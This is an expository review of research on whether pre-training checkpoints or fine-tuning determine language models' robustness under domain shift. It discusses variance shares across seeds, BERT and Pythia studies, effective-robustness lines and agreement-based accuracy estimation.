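Suppose the firm has several checkpoints that differ only in their pre-training seed and fine-tunes each one five times on book reviews. On airline reviews, the checkpoints' true averages have a standard deviation of 6 points, and runs from the same checkpoint have a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances of independent effects add, so the total variance is 6² + 3² = 45, and the checkpoint's share is 36/45, or 80%.

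In practice, the firm knows only each checkpoint's average over five runs, which includes some fine-tuning noise. These averages have a variance of 36 + 9/5 = 37.8, so the firm must subtract the 1.8 due to noise to get back to 36. Without this correction, checkpoints would seem to matter even if they were all equally good. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues make the correction in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021). With only one run per checkpoint, the firm would see a variance of 45 and could not separate the variance due to checkpoints from the variance due to fine-tuning.

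Many papers report an F statistic instead of a share. To get F, we multiply the variance of the averages by the number of runs per checkpoint, n, and divide by the variance within checkpoints. In the example, F is 5 × 37.8 / 9 = 21. The share follows from

share due to the checkpoint = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

which here is 20/25, or 80% again.

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their models with 14 fine-tuning seeds each, and the pre-training seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in mixed-group accuracy. They picked these seven to cover the range from worst to best, which inflates the figure. In a second experiment with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%. The standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points between models and 2.1 between fine-tuning runs of the same model. Both are small because most randomly chosen models hardly generalise.

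The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models in the middle of the range. Of the seven models, the strongest always scored between 34% and 45%, and the two weakest never exceeded 10%. One model in between scored anywhere from 9% to 31%, depending on the fine-tuning seed. The checkpoint therefore determines the result more closely for some models than for others, and an average share doesn't show this difference.

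### Representations as the proposed cause

In Yang and Park's explanation, each run forms its own internal map of the cities, which determines what fine-tuning can achieve. If the map places the two groups of cities correctly relative to each other, the model can learn the angle task by using the map. If not, fine-tuning can still fit the same-group examples by distorting the map, but the model then fails on mixed groups. Consistent with this, models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better, although the correlation was moderate (−0.40).

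The correlation could have other causes, so Yang and Park changed the representations directly. In one experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal vectors throughout pre-training and fine-tuning. Mixed-group accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17%. The benefit must therefore come from the correct geometry and not just from a fixed label for each city.

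In another experiment, they copied the representation of one of the best models into two of the worst. They did this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · ‖h(x) − h*(x)‖²

where h(x) is the recipient's internal vector after the fifth layer for input x, h*(x) is the other model's vector for the same input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They first trained the poor models with this penalty on ordinary pre-training text and then kept it on during fine-tuning. Mixed-group accuracy rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs instead had no such effect, even though the outputs became more alike.

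The experiment that best supports the view used models pre-trained without any statement relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models got above 20% accuracy. Yang and Park then supplied the missing relations in a further round of training before the angle task, but none of 25 runs got above 19%. Copying the representation of a model with a joint map raised accuracy to 32%. At least in this small world, later training could not make up for the relations missing from pre-training, even when its data included them.

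Copying a representation requires a better model of the same kind to copy from. It is also only a partial remedy, since 28% is far below the 90% that models reached with the true coordinates. The same penalty can instead use the model's own earlier representation as the target, which slows changes to the map and requires no better model. This helped some models that already had a good map, but had no effect on those with a poor one.

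The penalty may be more useful for screening pre-trained models. Under ordinary fine-tuning, both good and bad models learn the same-group task, so same-group accuracy barely distinguishes them. With the penalty, models with a poor map can no longer distort it to fit the examples, and same-group accuracy ranges from 10% to 86%. A randomly chosen model that generalises then has a 95% chance of scoring higher on the same-group task than a randomly chosen model that doesn't. A developer with several pre-training runs could use this to choose between them without any target data. Nobody has shown that this works on anything like product reviews.

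Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each of which has ten public versions that differ only in pre-training seed. They taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lives in and which country each city belongs to. The training data also included questions about which country 240 of these people live in. They then tested the models on the same question about the other 160, which required combining two facts learned separately. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger one. Some of this range may be fine-tuning noise, because each version was fine-tuned with only one seed. Copying a deep layer from a strong version of Pythia-160M raised the weakest version's score from 22% to 40%, while tying the weakest version to its own representation at the same layer raised it only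 to 26%.

Two versions of the larger model served as the strong models to copy from. One of them scored only 30% with ordinary fine-tuning, as low as any of the ten, but Yang and Park chose it because it scored 48% with the penalty on. A model's score after ordinary fine-tuning therefore reflects both its representation and the damage fine-tuning does to that representation.

The angle task is also close to an ideal case for the view, because a model with a correct map of the cities has most of what it needs to answer the mixed-group questions. Airline reviews are less suited to it, because they contain new vocabulary and new kinds of complaint that no single representation would cover.

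### Evidence from BERT checkpoints

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) had already found signs that the pre-training seed matters in a real language model. In *The MultiBERTs*, they released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their pre-training seed. They fine-tuned each version five times on MNLI's sentence pairs and tested the resulting models on HANS, the challenge set on which cues such as shared words can mislead.

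Sellam and colleagues counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. On HANS, models from the same pre-trained checkpoint agreed on 92.2% of examples and models from different checkpoints on 88.1%. On the pairs for which the cue gives the wrong answer, which they call anti-stereotypical, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points across checkpoints.

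These figures support the view less strongly than they seem to. Two models from the same checkpoint disagree on 11.7% of the anti-stereotypical pairs, and two from different checkpoints disagree on 18.1%. The change of checkpoint therefore accounts for 6.4 of the 18.1 points, or about 35%. On ordinary MNLI pairs, disagreement rises from 6.4% to 9.9%, so the change of checkpoint again accounts for about 35% of the total. Predictions are less stable overall on HANS, but the pre-training seed is not relatively more important there.

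McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, show that accuracy under distribution shift can vary widely among models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. They fine-tuned a single BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, changing only the fine-tuning seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on the part of HANS that tests pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

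McCoy and colleagues think that fine-tuning can reach many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that BERT is not strongly biased towards any of them. If so, the pre-trained weights leave much of the fine-tuned model's robustness undetermined. But their experiment cannot show how much the choice of checkpoint matters, because it includes only one. Their 100 models were also fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and on the sixth the released BERT checkpoint may be like Yang and Park's middling models. A supporter of the view could add that better pre-training would give the model a stronger bias, as RoBERTa's slow shift towards grammatical rules suggests.

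Zhong and colleagues pre-trained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every model five times. For each test example, they split the variance in whether the model was right into a part due to pre-training and a part due to fine-tuning. The fine-tuning part was two to eight times as large as the pre-training part. On MNLI, the pre-training seed accounted for 32% of the total variance for the smallest model and 14% for the largest. These tests used held-out examples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, where, on this view, the starting weights should matter least.

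A checkpoint's apparent influence can also depend on whether we measure individual predictions or overall accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that two mid-sized BERT models with different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 8% of examples but differed in accuracy by only 0.1 points, because each was right on many examples that the other got wrong. If a checkpoint pushes many predictions in the same direction, it can account for a modest share of the variance in individual predictions but a much larger share of the variance in accuracy.

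D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints of the large BERT model 20 times each on MNLI. They measured the accuracy of all 100 models on HANS and on stress tests, in which the sentence pairs contain problems such as spelling errors and irrelevant phrases. They report F statistics, which the formula above converts into shares.

| Study | Model | Test | Quantity that varies | Share due to the pre-training seed |
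|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Park | Six-layer model, 43 random checkpoints | Mixed-group angles | Accuracy | 74% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BERT-Large | MNLI, same genres | Accuracy | 3% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BERT-Large | MNLI, other genres | Accuracy | 49% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BERT-Large | HANS | Accuracy | 16% |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BERT-Large | Spelling errors, same genres | Accuracy | 55% |
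| Sellam and colleagues | BERT-Base | MNLI | Predictions | 35% |
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT-Base | HANS, anti-stereotypical | Predictions | 35% |
| Zhong and colleagues | BERT-Mini | MNLI | Predictions | 32% |
| Zhong and colleagues | BERT-Large | MNLI | Predictions | 14% |

The shares of variance for BERT-Large accuracy are rough estimates because they come from only five checkpoints. The usual 95% interval for HANS runs from about 3% to 67%. The checkpoint can also account for a large share of the variance when the total variance is small. It accounts for about half on MNLI pairs from other genres, but all 100 models scored between 83.8% and 84.7% on those pairs, so the choice of checkpoint would make little practical difference there.

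Even so, these results give little support to the strong claim that the pre-trained weights decide robustness. On HANS, the best-known test of whether a model has learned shortcuts, most of the variation seems to come from fine-tuning. The checkpoint does have an effect, and on some stress tests it is about as large as the effect of fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues also found that accuracy on MNLI was a poor predictor of accuracy on most of the stress tests. Its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI accuracy would not have helped.

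How much the pre-trained weights decide probably depends on the fine-tuning data too. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, found that changing only the fine-tuning seed caused sizeable differences between BERT models, especially on small datasets, and that the best of many runs did much better than the average one. A firm that fine-tunes on a few thousand book reviews can therefore expect more variation between seeds than researchers who use the much larger MNLI dataset.

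There are also theoretical reasons not to expect one percentage for all cases. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes four regimes of fine-tuning, and the result depends heavily on the pre-trained weights in some and much less in others. This dependence helps when the new task uses exactly the features that pre-training required. When the new task shares no features with pre-training, fine-tuning works best if it changes the features substantially and depends less on the pre-trained weights.

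### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In practice, the firm will probably choose between models from different developers rather than between seeds. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of the base model with that of the fine-tuning data by swapping the data between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have 7 and 11 billion parameters. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both models on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination.

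They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. Each fine-tuned model has 32 scores, and if pre-training is the main source of the biases, models with the same base should have similar scores.

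Models with the same base did cluster together, but only faintly. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is 1 when the groups are perfectly separate and around 0 when there is no grouping. Using one score per bias, grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Using separate scores for thousands of scenarios, both groupings were statistically significant, but grouping by base still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034).

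Two of the biases show the base model's contribution more clearly. Fine-tuning brought them out, but the base model largely determined their direction. One is the tendency to let prior beliefs influence whether a logically valid argument seems valid. Both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning, but after their developers' fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The other bias, an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, also went in opposite directions in the two models. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

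Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adapters for most of these runs, which may favour the base model because adapters freeze the pre-trained weights. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and another set of conversations, so adapters are probably not the whole explanation. A more serious limitation is that OLMo and T5 differ in so many ways that we cannot tell which part of pre-training is responsible. The study also measures lasting tendencies, not performance on a new domain. Its results make it more plausible that a base model's tendencies survive fine-tuning, but those tendencies could survive without affecting the drop in performance from books to airlines.

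### Comparing pre-training recipes with the Multi-Bootstrap

Suppose someone claims that a new way of pre-training BERT makes it more robust. If they compare one checkpoint from the new recipe with one from the old, the difference may be due to luck with the seeds or the test examples. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both.

1. Test every checkpoint on every example. If there are several fine-tuning runs per checkpoint, average over them.
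2. Draw a new set of checkpoints from the existing ones at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score for the new sets.
4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how far the average might have differed with other seeds and other examples.

To compare two recipes, we calculate the difference between their average scores in each round. The share of rounds in which the supposed improvement is negative serves as a p-value. If the new recipe starts from the old checkpoints, for example by training each of them further on airline reviews, we draw the same checkpoints for both recipes and compare each one with its earlier version. The same pairing would suit checkpoints first fine-tuned on another labelled dataset. If the two recipes have separate checkpoints,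 we draw them separately, which usually leaves more uncertainty.

Sellam and colleagues tried this on gender stereotypes. They tested which person in a sentence a model linked to a pronoun and measured how closely its choices correlated with the actual share of women in 60 occupations. The correlation averaged 0.42 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across checkpoints and classifier runs, and most of the variance came from the checkpoints. Pre-training mattered more here than in most of the tests above, perhaps because Sellam and colleagues froze BERT and trained only a small classifier on top.

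They then trained each checkpoint further on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. This lowered the average correlation to 0.26, with a p-value of 0.001. Using such text from the start of pre-training gave 0.19, which looks better, but the p-value for the difference between the two recipes was 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If they had resampled only the checkpoints and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value would have been 0.005, and they would have wrongly concluded that the difference was well established.

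The method needs several checkpoints from each recipe, but most published models have only one. We can check whether RoBERTa's score lies outside the range of the 25 BERT models, but we cannot tell how much its score would vary if Facebook trained it again. RoBERTa's three-point lead over BERT on kitchen reviews comes from one checkpoint of each model, so we do not know how much of it RoBERTa's training recipe would reproduce. The original BERT checkpoint is not entirely typical either. It did better than all 25 of Sellam and colleagues' versions at recognising duplicate questions, and worse than their models at answering questions about a passage.

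### From small models to large ones

Yang and Park's main experiment uses tiny models, and they say they do not know whether the lottery exists in pre-training at scale. Some evidence suggests that seeds matter less as models grow. Zhong and colleagues found that the pre-training seed accounted for a smaller share of the variance in the largest BERT than in the smallest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

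*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar result at 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text and checked one setting with three seeds. The overall effect had much the same direction and size with each seed, but a small improvement in recalling text word for word appeared with only two of them.

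Other results suggest the opposite. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Their accuracy on standard benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was the same and only the random starting weights differed. Scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, were fairly stable, as was the models' success at predicting text. The stability in text prediction fits Yang and Park's finding that pre-training loss poorly predicts what a model can do later.

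Chance may matter most for abilities that a model can only just acquire, which would reconcile these findings. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), earlier work found that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on the seed, and that larger models succeed more often. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes this to competition within the network, since a small model cannot learn everything in its training data and the seed influences which abilities it acquires. If that is right, two large models that differ only in their seed should do about equally well on airline reviews, which are easy for them, but could differ on a task they can only just learn.

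These studies of models with more than a billion parameters did not fine-tune the models on one domain and test them on another. They measured how much chance variation pre-training produces, but not how much of it would remain after the firm fine-tuned such a model on its book reviews.

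## The view that performance on the source domain predicts the rest

Suppose the firm fine-tunes ten pre-trained models on its book reviews and ranks them by accuracy on held-out book reviews. Some people think this ranking already contains most of what the firm can learn about the models' accuracy on airline reviews. If they are right, also knowing which models started from BERT and which from RoBERTa adds little. A better initialisation would still make a model more accurate on book reviews, and its accuracy on airline reviews would rise at the usual rate. On a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy, the model would move up the common line but not above it, so its effective robustness would stay near zero.

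The view concerns the choice between pre-trained models. Its supporters can therefore accept that models trained from random weights are less accurate on shifted data than pre-trained models with the same source-domain accuracy, as Miller and colleagues found for wildlife photographs.

Many researchers assume a weak version of this view. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, studied whether models that do well on one target dataset also do well on others. Before comparing the target scores, they removed the part that in-domain performance predicts, because otherwise the comparison would mostly have reflected the tendency of better models to do better on every dataset.

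### Over 350 question-answering models

The main evidence for language models comes from Awadalla and colleagues, who tested their models on 16 question-answering datasets. Their source domain was SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase from an accompanying Wikipedia passage. In ordinary fine-tuning, the head scores every word in the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. The F1 score measures how many words the chosen phrase shares with the correct one. The other 15 datasets, used only as targets, include questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles.

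The initialisations came from eleven model families and had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model's SQuAD score against its average score on the 15 targets. Almost every model scored lower on the targets than on SQuAD, and the fully fine-tuned models followed a common trend.

Architecture made no visible difference to effective robustness when the models had the same kind of head, even though BERT and its relatives process a whole passage at once, GPT-2 processes it from left to right, and T5 combines the two designs. Size made little difference among BERT models or among GPT-2 models. Low-rank adapters and similar methods were as robust as full fine-tuning. Two adversarial training methods designed to improve robustness did not improve it.

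The model families also differ in their pre-training text, so one family's better design could offset its poorer corpus and hide both effects. This matters less if we only want to compare whole initialisations, because anyone who downloads a model gets its architecture and pre-training together. It would also be quite a coincidence if the two effects cancelled out in every family.

Most of the points on the plot come from a single fine-tuning run. To check the effect of chance, Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned the large RoBERTa six times with different heads and data orders, and found negligible differences in average effective robustness. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, found a wide spread on one part of HANS. An average over 15 natural datasets probably depends much less on the seed than a test built around a single shortcut.

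Some individual targets departed from the average pattern:

- On new questions about Wikipedia, models scored almost as well as on SQuAD, which uses the same kind of text.
- On DROP, a reading test on which other researchers have used arithmetic programs to improve scores, the trend had a bend in it. Target scores rose quickly only once a model had passed an F1 score of about 70 on SQuAD.
- On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, the trend was flatter, so progress on SQuAD brought less progress on the target.

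A trend fitted to the average of many targets may therefore mislead a firm that cares about only one. A close fit over a wide range of models can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. If SQuAD scores range from very poor to nearly human, two good models can differ by a couple of points on the target and still both appear to lie on the line.

### Prompted models and small training sets

The clearest exceptions to the trend were models that had seen few or no labelled examples. Awadalla and colleagues tested some models zero-shot and gave others one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt. Both groups lay well above the line for fine-tuned models, meaning they were more robust than fine-tuned models with similar SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context one by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

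Models fine-tuned on 16 to 1,024 examples followed two different trends. Those given a new head for picking out the answer stayed close to the ordinary line, while those that kept their original output layer and generated the answer as text were more robust. As the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the GPT models' SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell. The view that fine-tuning determines robustness offers an explanation for that loss.

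These exceptions weaken the claim that a source score is all we need, since we also have to know the adaptation method. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the initialisation adds little, because the same pre-trained weights can produce a model above the line or on it. But two models with over a billion parameters, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were more robust than the other models that learned to generate answers from a few examples. Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether the models' size or architecture was responsible. Initialisations may differ in robustness at first, and a large fine-tuning set may then remove most of the difference.

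Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for natural language inference and sentiment analysis, two other tasks, in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* BERT fine-tuned to fill in the answer as a word was more robust on average than BERT fine-tuned with a new head, but only when the training set was small. The advantage disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment, so a firm with several thousand book reviews should not expect to benefit from it.

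Their zero-shot results were less favourable than those for question answering. Although the zero-shot models had seen no labelled source data, they lay on or below the trend for BERT models that had learned to fill in the answer. So avoiding labelled source data does not guarantee extra robustness.

### One line for models with different pre-training text

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the pre-training text matters. They fine-tuned eleven language models: three sizes of OPT, four of GPT-2, one GPT-Neo, Llama 2, and two versions of Llama 2 that others had already trained to follow instructions. The models' developers had pre-trained them on different mixtures of books, stories, news, Reddit posts and other text.

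After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the models lay on one line for each of four target datasets, which had questions about text from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon. After fine-tuning on MNLI's sentence pairs, they also lay on one line for MNLI pairs from other genres and for SNLI. The instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 lay on the same lines.

Image models pre-trained on different datasets can differ in robustness even when their source accuracy is equal. Saxena and colleagues suspect that language models differ less because their training corpora are more alike. If so, language models may fall on a single line only because developers use similar corpora, and a model trained mainly on medical papers might not lie on it.

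Some of these shifts were also too mild to test the view well. Scores barely fell on the Wikipedia and New York Times questions or on the other MNLI genres. When a shift has so little effect, every model's score on the new data is close to its source score, whatever its starting weights. The results for Reddit, Amazon and SNLI are better evidence.

### Estimating target accuracy from agreement

If models lie on a line, the firm can estimate their accuracy on airline reviews without labelling any. The method relies on an earlier finding from *Agreement-on-the-Line*. When source and target accuracy follow a line on the probit scale, with slope a and intercept b, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other often follows the same line:

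Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

We need correct labels to measure accuracy, but to measure agreement we only need two models' predictions. The firm could proceed as follows.

1. Fine-tune several models on the labelled book reviews.
2. For each pair of models, count how often they give the same answer on held-out book reviews and on unlabelled airline reviews.
3. Fit a line through the pairs on the probit scale. If the points are widely scattered, stop, because accuracy probably does not follow a line either.
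4. Put each model's accuracy on book reviews into the equation for that line.

With the line from the earlier example, a model with 90% accuracy on books should get about 75% on airlines.

The method fails if the models are too similar. Suppose the firm fine-tunes one pre-trained model several times, and the resulting models make the same mistakes on airline reviews. They will agree about as often on airline reviews as on book reviews, so the line for agreement will lie near the diagonal. The firm would then predict close to 90% accuracy on airline reviews when the true accuracy is 75%.

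Saxena and colleagues tried three ways of making such models differ: a new random head for each one, a new order of the training data, and a different random tenth of the data. They studied 450 fine-tuning runs from GPT-2 and OPT. Only random heads reliably made the line for agreement match the line for accuracy. With the other two methods, the models agreed too often on the target.

As a result, the estimates were most accurate with random heads. On the Amazon questions, the estimated score was off by 6.3% of the true score on average with random heads, 10.3% with different data orders and 16.2% with different subsets. On SNLI, the errors were 11.7%, 15.4% and 15.5%, respectively. Saxena and colleagues have no theory of why the head matters so much. But the result shows that light fine-tuning from identical pre-trained weights can produce models that make different errors on the target,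 even though their accuracies stay on a common line.

The estimates were better when the collection included several pre-trained models as well as several heads. The average error fell to 3.6% on Amazon and 1.6% on the New York Times, compared with 7.3% and 2.8% for the best method based on the models' confidence.

Agreement is much less useful for deciding whether one initialisation is more robust than another. The simple procedure above gives any two models with the same accuracy on books the same estimate for airlines. It assumes that neither initialisation has an advantage, so we still need labelled target data to test the view itself. Saxena and colleagues also warn that the method was unreliable for pre-trained models tested zero-shot.

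### Model size and pre-training data

An early comparison gives the view mixed support. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) built a benchmark from seven text datasets with realistic shifts and compared BERT and similar models with older methods, such as classifiers that only count words. The pre-trained models' scores fell by much less. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, which fits the later results for question answering. But more diverse pre-training data could help, which does not fit the view so well.

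A smaller drop is also not the same as higher effective robustness, and pre-trained models may not keep their advantage over older methods under all conditions. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that the pre-trained ones gave less robust representations than the older ones when the data was noisy.

Liu and colleagues compared models at equal source performance. They fine-tuned each pre-trained model on subsets of the source data of different sizes, then interpolated between the results to estimate each model's target score at any given source score. This also let them measure sample efficiency, or how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given source score. A more sample-efficient model might be more robust, since it has had less opportunity to learn quirks of the source data.

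They used 14 datasets and changed one property of the starting point at a time. They varied size with five BERT models of two to 24 layers, and pre-training data with versions of RoBERTa trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Larger models and models with more pre-training data were more sample-efficient on every task, but the effect on average robustness depended on the task.

| Change to the starting point | Language inference | Sentiment analysis | Question answering |
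|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Little effect | More robust | Little effect |
| More pre-training text | More robust | More robust | No significant effect |

The view therefore fits the results best on question answering, the task on which Awadalla and colleagues tested it. It fits worst on sentiment analysis, the firm's own task, where both size and pre-training text raised target scores by more than the source scores would predict.

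Average robustness again predicted robustness on individual target datasets poorly. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and tested them on full-length reviews (IMDb), larger models were less robust. They did better on the sentences but no better on the full reviews, because the extra parameters did not help with longer text. In question answering, pre-training on more text did not improve average robustness, but it did improve robustness on BioASQ, a set of medical questions.

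The results for language inference seem to conflict with those of Saxena and colleagues, who found that models pre-trained on different text fall on the same line. The amount of text may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' largest corpus had a billion tokens, while the published models in the other study were all pre-trained on far more. Perhaps pre-training on more text raises the line at first but then has no further effect.

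Experiments with images show this pattern. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) investigated what makes pre-trained models more robust than models trained from scratch when both are fine-tuned or trained on wildlife photographs. The source and target photographs came from different cameras. Pre-training on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as random starting weights. Pre-training on 25,000 images clearly improved robustness, even though the fine-tuning set had about 130,000, and larger pre-training sets improved it further.

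But more pre-training data did not keep raising the line. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. Some of these were pre-trained on 400 million images, over 300 times as many as ImageNet contains, but they still fell on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet.

Ramanujan and colleagues then held the number of images fixed and changed what the images showed. The task was to name animals, but pre-training on ImageNet's objects gave as much robustness as pre-training on its animals. Drawing 60,000 images from a quarter as many classes made no difference, nor did drawing each broad class from fewer subclasses, such as fewer breeds of dog. Pre-training did help less after more extreme changes, such as replacing photographs with computer-generated fractals or merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into a handful of broad ones.

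This may also explain why diverse pre-training text seemed to improve robustness in the study by Hendrycks and colleagues. Language models pre-trained on more varied text have often been trained on more of it too, as RoBERTa was compared with BERT, so the benefit might come from the amount of text. None of these studies varied the diversity of text while holding its quantity fixed, and results from wildlife photographs may not apply to text. They do not apply to all images either, since pre-training did not raise the line for satellite photographs.

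There is some evidence that a language model's source performance also predicts its out-of-distribution performance better than its internal geometry does. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines measures such as effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a set of vectors uses. The effective rank of the models' final-layer vectors had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their loss on computer code, the out-of-distribution test. But adding effective rank to a predictive model did not improve its predictions, and in-distribution loss was the better predictor. These models were not fine-tuned, so the result bears only indirectly on the view that representations determine robustness.

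### Near-equal source scores, unequal target scores

The most serious recent challenge comes from models that predict human behaviour. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen language models on Psych-101, a record of 10.7 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Each model read a description of the experiment and a participant's earlier choices, then predicted the next one. The source test used new participants in Psych-101 experiments, and the target test used 18 experiments not in the fine-tuning data.

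They measured performance by mean negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to what the person did. Lower scores are better. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a model that gives each of two options a probability of 50% scores 0.693.

Oh and Gobet focused on eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, which could all read equally long inputs. On the source test, the eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537, equivalent to typical probabilities of 60% and 58% for the choice the person made. On the new experiments, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, or from 45% to 36%, a spread almost nine times as wide. The score levels on the source test and the new experiments are not comparable, because some of the new experiments offer more options or ask for a number.

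The source figures above cover 38 experiments for which a specialised psychological model exists. The averages below cover all 46 experiments in the source test and show each model before and after fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Source, before | Source, after | New experiments, before | New experiments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
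| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 1.14 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 1.02 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The wide spread on the new experiments could still fit the view. If the line relating source to target performance is steep, small differences on the source go with large ones on the target. Within each family, the models that did better on the source also did better on the new experiments, as we would expect if the line were steep.

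However, Qwen and Llama models seem to need separate lines relating source scores to scores on the new experiments. The largest models in each family tie at 0.64 on the source, but the Qwen model scores 0.79 on the new experiments and the Llama model 0.88. The 4-billion Qwen model is slightly worse than the 8-billion Llama model on the source but clearly better on the new experiments.

Rounding does not explain this. The largest Qwen model leads the largest Llama model by about 0.004 on the 38-experiment average. Among the Qwen models, a gain of 0.01 on the source goes with a gain of about 0.07 on the new experiments, so we would expect a gap of roughly 0.03 there, but the actual gap is 0.09.

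More than four-fifths of that gap comes from four of the 18 experiments. Two ask people for a numerical rating, and two test how people interpret language, such as working out which object a speaker means. The Llama model was already behind on all four before fine-tuning. On the other 14 experiments, the average gap is only about 0.02. The Qwen model's advantage therefore looks more like a few skills that it had before fine-tuning and kept than like general robustness.

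Oh and Gobet offer a different explanation for the narrow range of source scores. People's choices are partly random, so even an ideal model could not predict them all, and the fine-tuned models may be close to the best possible score. Several of their results fit this explanation. Each doubling of the fine-tuning data helped the largest Qwen model less than the one before, and an earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored in the same narrow range. However, they cannot rule out that the training method sets the limit instead.

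A ceiling would make it hard to tell good models apart on the source test. The probit scale cannot correct for a ceiling at an unknown point below 100%. So the results probably reflect both compressed scores on the source test and a real difference between starting points.

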